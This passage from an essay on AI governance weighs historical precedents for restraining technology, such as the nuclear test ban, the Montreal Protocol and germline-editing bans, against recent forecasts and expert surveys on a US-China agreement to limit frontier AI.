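Preparation can make the last stage of a negotiation quick. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after years of unsuccessful talks. The three countries had suspended testing while they negotiated, from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A similar temporary halt would keep AI from advancing faster than the talks, though each side would have to accept it before a full inspection system existed.

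Governments can also keep changing a treaty after they sign it. By 1998 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had adjusted or amended it seven times. They can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers without every member ratifying the change, a procedure that would suit compute thresholds well.

### Has anyone restrained a valuable technology?

Sceptics object that no agreement has ever slowed a valuable general-purpose technology. They seem to be right, at least if slowing means holding back the whole technology. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers of the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made mechanised armies much easier to prevent. Such a ban would have hurt drivers, farmers and factories, and the powers never agreed to one.

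The world has shown restraint over human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit. More than 70 countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Few scientists have imitated him, even though the basic tools are cheap and widely available.

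This carries over to AI only partly. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them, and no country falls behind its rivals by waiting. The restraint also covers only one use of gene editing. The technology itself kept advancing, and regulators approved the first treatment based on the CRISPR editing method in 2023. The case therefore supports red lines on the direction of AI much better than limits on its pace. Even this restraint may not last, since the US start-up Preventive raised $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

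The lack of a precedent is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Governments had no comparable reason to slow down electricity or cars, because hardly anyone thought either might cause human extinction. History shows that governments won't give up large civilian benefits for a modest gain in security, but not what they would do if they believed their own survival was at stake. At present, most of them don't appear to believe that.

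### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts are mostly pessimistic about a limit on frontier AI. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the September talks, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the US and China would reach an agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement, and the two leaders set up a dialogue but did not agree to any limits.

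Forecasters give weaker agreements higher odds. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) counts any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", and in July 2025 the forecast was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. An almost identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether the two countries will sign one. In January 2025 its forecast was 35%, 59% and 71% for the same years, with only 19 forecasters. Signing a treaty is easier than ratifying it, but a gap that large mostly suggests that neither forecast deserves much weight.

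In July 2026, Metaculus gave a 35% chance that a new international organization focused on AI safety would start before 2029 with at least three G7 members (*Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*). Such an organization could start without the US or China.

Specialists in foreign policy are also doubtful. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey of 362 people between April and June 2026. More than 80% scored the likely coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average score was 32. Respondents thought a deal between the US and China was the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in Beijing expect.

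Forecasters are more confident that governments will act alone. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the survey's definition because the models had already been released, but it showed how quickly a government can restrict a model when it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

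An accident could change these odds. More than 70% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought a serious one would make AI governance more coherent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031. If Chatham House is right that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, supporters of an agreement could wait a long time.
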